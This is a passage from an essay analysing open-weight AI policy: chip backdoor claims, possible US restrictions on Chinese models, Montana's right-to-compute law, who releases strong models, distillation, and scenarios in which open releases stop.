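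A remote switch would let someone stop a machine, which knowing its location does not. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denies that its chips contain one. The company argues that a hidden switch would be a permanent weakness that criminals or hostile states could find. It cites the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since few foreign governments would buy a chip that Washington could turn off. The Decoder reports that China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned the company about backdoors.

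The available evidence suggests that a holder's machine will keep running even if its seller or the US government wants it to stop. A tracking law could still weaken the holder's position, even without a remote off switch. A server that never connects to the internet can't answer a location check, so a strict law might treat the most independent machines as the most suspicious. The likely penalty would be a refusal to sell the owner more chips, which wouldn't affect the current machine but would matter a great deal when it wore out.

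Nvidia has also gained leverage. It reportedly asks cloud companies for lists of their customers before it allocates scarce chips, and can take chips back if the intended data centre runs late. Nvidia may therefore know about a firm that rents from one of these companies, even if it has never dealt with that firm.

### American measures on Chinese open-weight models

The US government has been much more hesitant to restrict model weights than chips. In July 2026, the success of Chinese models led to speculation that the government would restrict open-weight models. Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies responded with an open letter against "premature restrictions", which they said would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas (Chow 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). They wanted the United States to build a strong open ecosystem.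 Nvidia and Meta had a direct interest, since Nvidia sells the hardware for running open-weight models and Meta was about to release one.

By November, officials were discussing a much milder measure than a ban. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), another Reuters report, describes a plan to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Supporters hoped this would discourage companies from using the models without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan was gaining support, and the government had not yet restricted or punished any Chinese AI company.

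Bans, procurement rules and disclosure would affect existing users in different ways.

| Measure | A company that uses a Chinese model through an American host | A company with a copy on its own server |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | Loses the model when the host complies | Breaks the law if it continues, but officials have to find out |
| Rule for government purchases | Keeps the model except in government work | Keeps the model except in government work |
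| Duty to disclose | Keeps the model but may lose customers | Keeps the model but may lose customers |

An American ban on Chinese models would easily reach Airbnb, which runs them only through approved American service providers. The media company Thomson Reuters retrained Alibaba's Qwen and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure, so a ban would work there only if the company complied, as a large public company almost certainly would. A private person with a copy on a hard drive might not comply, and a firm in Lisbon wouldn't have to. Even a strict ban would therefore remove Chinese models mainly from the most visible organisations, though it could also make downloads harder to find everywhere if American hosting sites took the files down.

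A ban or a disclosure rule would have to define "Chinese model." The coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, and a model trained on a Chinese model's answers may contain none of that model's weights. If the definition covered every model derived from a Chinese one, many companies might not know that it applied to them, but if it covered only the original file, a little retraining would be enough to avoid it.

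Procurement rules are easier to justify, since a government can choose its own suppliers without telling anyone else what to run. Texas and New York banned DeepSeek's app from state-government devices in early 2025. But a rule written for an app may not suit a downloaded model, because only the app sends information to the developer's service. Governments also need to enforce procurement rules within their own agencies. Reuters reported in September 2026 that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

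Espionage is not the only argument for discouragement. Officials who take a hard line on China fear that Beijing is using cheap models to make American companies dependent on Chinese AI, much as Lutnick hoped to do with American chips. The comparison fits future models better than weights that someone has already downloaded, which the maker can't withdraw. A company that has built its products around Kimi will want Moonshot's future models, and Moonshot can decide whether to publish them and on what terms. Running the model on American servers also doesn't fix slanted answers or weak code, and the chair of the House committee on China made a similar point when he welcomed the plan.

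### Right-to-compute laws

Montana passed the first American "right to compute" law in April 2025. The Right to Compute Act allows the state to restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. American courts apply a similar test to laws that limit fundamental rights, and such laws often fail it. The Act defines computational resources broadly enough to include software and machine learning, so it should protect a Montanan's downloaded model as well as the computer that runs it.

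The act protects property that people already hold from state and local government. It would help if, say, a county tried to forbid residents to run open-weight models at home, but most of the dangers in question come from elsewhere, as have the actual restrictions on AI so far. A state law can't override a federal one, so a federal ban on Chinese models or a federal rule on tracking chips would still apply in Montana. The act also doesn't require Nvidia to sell anyone a chip, Anthropic to keep an account open, or Meta to publish another model.

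The words "lawful purposes" also limit the act's protection. If another valid law made it illegal to possess a certain model, the owner could challenge that law in court but couldn't simply cite the right to compute as permission. The act protects a company's data centre as much as a household's graphics card, so it doesn't help residents if the company uses its machines to outnumber them.

### Who publishes strong models

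For most of 2026, Chinese companies made most of the best downloadable models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, wrote in October that Chinese companies would have had more than 20 open-weight models better than the best Western one if not for two new American models, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Reflection's first model, Beam. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. France's Mistral had announced a strong model in October but had not yet released its weights.

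These companies publish models for different reasons, so a single event is less likely to stop them all. Amazon earns money when customers rent its servers to run Ergo, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run Nemotron or any other model. Moonshot and other developers use their licences to claim a share of what large hosting companies earn from their models. Meta lets companies use Muse Spark Open internally, but a business with more than $20 million in monthly revenue needs a separate agreement before it deploys the model. The licence also covers the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether anyone can safely use them to train another model. Lambert expects many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

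Muse Spark Open also shows how a trainer can publish a good model and keep a better one. It has 816 billion parameters, so at the earlier compression ratio its weights would take about 522 gigabytes and fit on a server with eight H100s. Lambert thinks it is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, released when Meta's service already offered version 1.3. A few days earlier, Meta had announced the much stronger Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Based on Pilz and colleagues' model, one would expect this from a company that gains customers through openness and an advantage through secrecy.

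There are some signs that Chinese releases could slow or stop. Chinese officials were reportedly discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models in June, and Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models closed. In October, Lambert asked why neither Moonshot nor Z.ai had released a successor to its summer model. Moonshot released one less than three weeks later, so a few months without a release is weak evidence of a slowdown. American sanctions on a Chinese developer could also remove one of its reasons for publishing the next model, by preventing American hosts from paying it, though they wouldn't affect existing copies of its models.

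### Distillation

A developer that lacks the resources to discover everything itself can learn from a better model's answers. This method, called distillation, can transfer abilities without anyone obtaining the better model's weights. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of using distillation to take American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In July, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the government could sanction companies found guilty of doing this. No sanctions had followed by late November.

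The laboratories' own terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on the output, and OpenAI shows summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, which would be more useful to a copier. The laboratories also look for suspicious accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might produce, so the company has to look for patterns across many accounts.

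The accusation doesn't show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from Claude. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, about 3 per cent of the text used to train the small INTELLECT-1. That is far too little to teach a model language, but it could be much of the material for later training, where good examples of reasoning and tool use matter more than quantity. If distillation explains much of the short lag, effective defences would lengthen the lag and increase the trainers' leverage over everyone else. The defences would also affect honest customers, who might have to prove their identity or accept less informative answers.

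Holders benefit from distillation too. CTGT used it to make a model without a Chinese model's censorship, and a clinic could use it to transfer a large model's skill at one task to a model that fits on the clinic's own graphics card. Trainers object to competitors distilling their models, but a contract term or filter that stops Moonshot may also stop the clinic.

### What is left if releases stop

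If only Chinese developers stopped releasing open weights, people who hold such weights would lose about three months, the gap Raschka measured between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo. Anyone with Kimi's weights could keep them until an American model overtook it. Holders would be worse off if every developer stopped at once, for instance after a catastrophe involving an open-weight model.

The table assumes that no one publishes the weights of strong models after 3 December 2026 and that the frontier keeps advancing at its recent pace. It uses Epoch AI's figure of 14 index points a year and a doubling time of 5.5 months for the length of tasks that closed models complete half the time. The task length starts at the same illustrative 12 hours as before.

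| | When releases end | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | 15 months | 27 months |
| Gap on Epoch's index | 4 points | 18 points | 32 points |
| Task length, best closed model | 12 hours | 54 hours | 247 hours |
| Task length, holder's model | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |

If releases of downloadable models stop, anyone who already has one keeps its current abilities. After two years, the model can still complete a day's work about half the time, at a lower running cost if chips get cheaper. It can use new tools and documents, and its owner can train it further on local examples. But its built-in knowledge becomes outdated, and its owner no longer gets the smaller, better models that would have made a gaming card more useful each year. A household that can run only small models today would need to buy more hardware to run a more capable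 one.

If the newest model's value to the invented clinic rises by £1,000 a year, the most a trainer could extract from the clinic rises from £10,000 to £12,000 over the two years. The invented building firm's chance of winning the contract had already fallen to 4 per cent after one year. If it falls in the same proportion again, it is 1.6 per cent after two years, and the most a trainer could extract from the firm reaches £484,000. That is slightly more than the £480,000 a trainer could have extracted at the start if the firm had owned no model.

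If releases of downloadable models ended, security would suffer most, because attackers could use closed models two years newer than anything a defender could run privately. A defender could still pay for a closed model to check its software if the trainer and the trainer's government allowed it. The organisations with the most to protect would therefore depend again on trainers and their governments, which they had bought servers to avoid.

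The shortage could end if other organisations started training models to publish. Z.ai spent about $216 million on research and development compute in the year to mid-2025. If the cost of reaching a given performance falls fourfold a year, as Ord assumed, repeating that work would cost $54 million one year later and $13.5 million after two. A few governments acting together could easily pay this, and the Swiss consortium has shown that public bodies can train and publish a model. The governments would also need experienced staff, in some countries a licence for the chips, and knowledge of the improved algorithms, which the leading developers increasingly keep secret.
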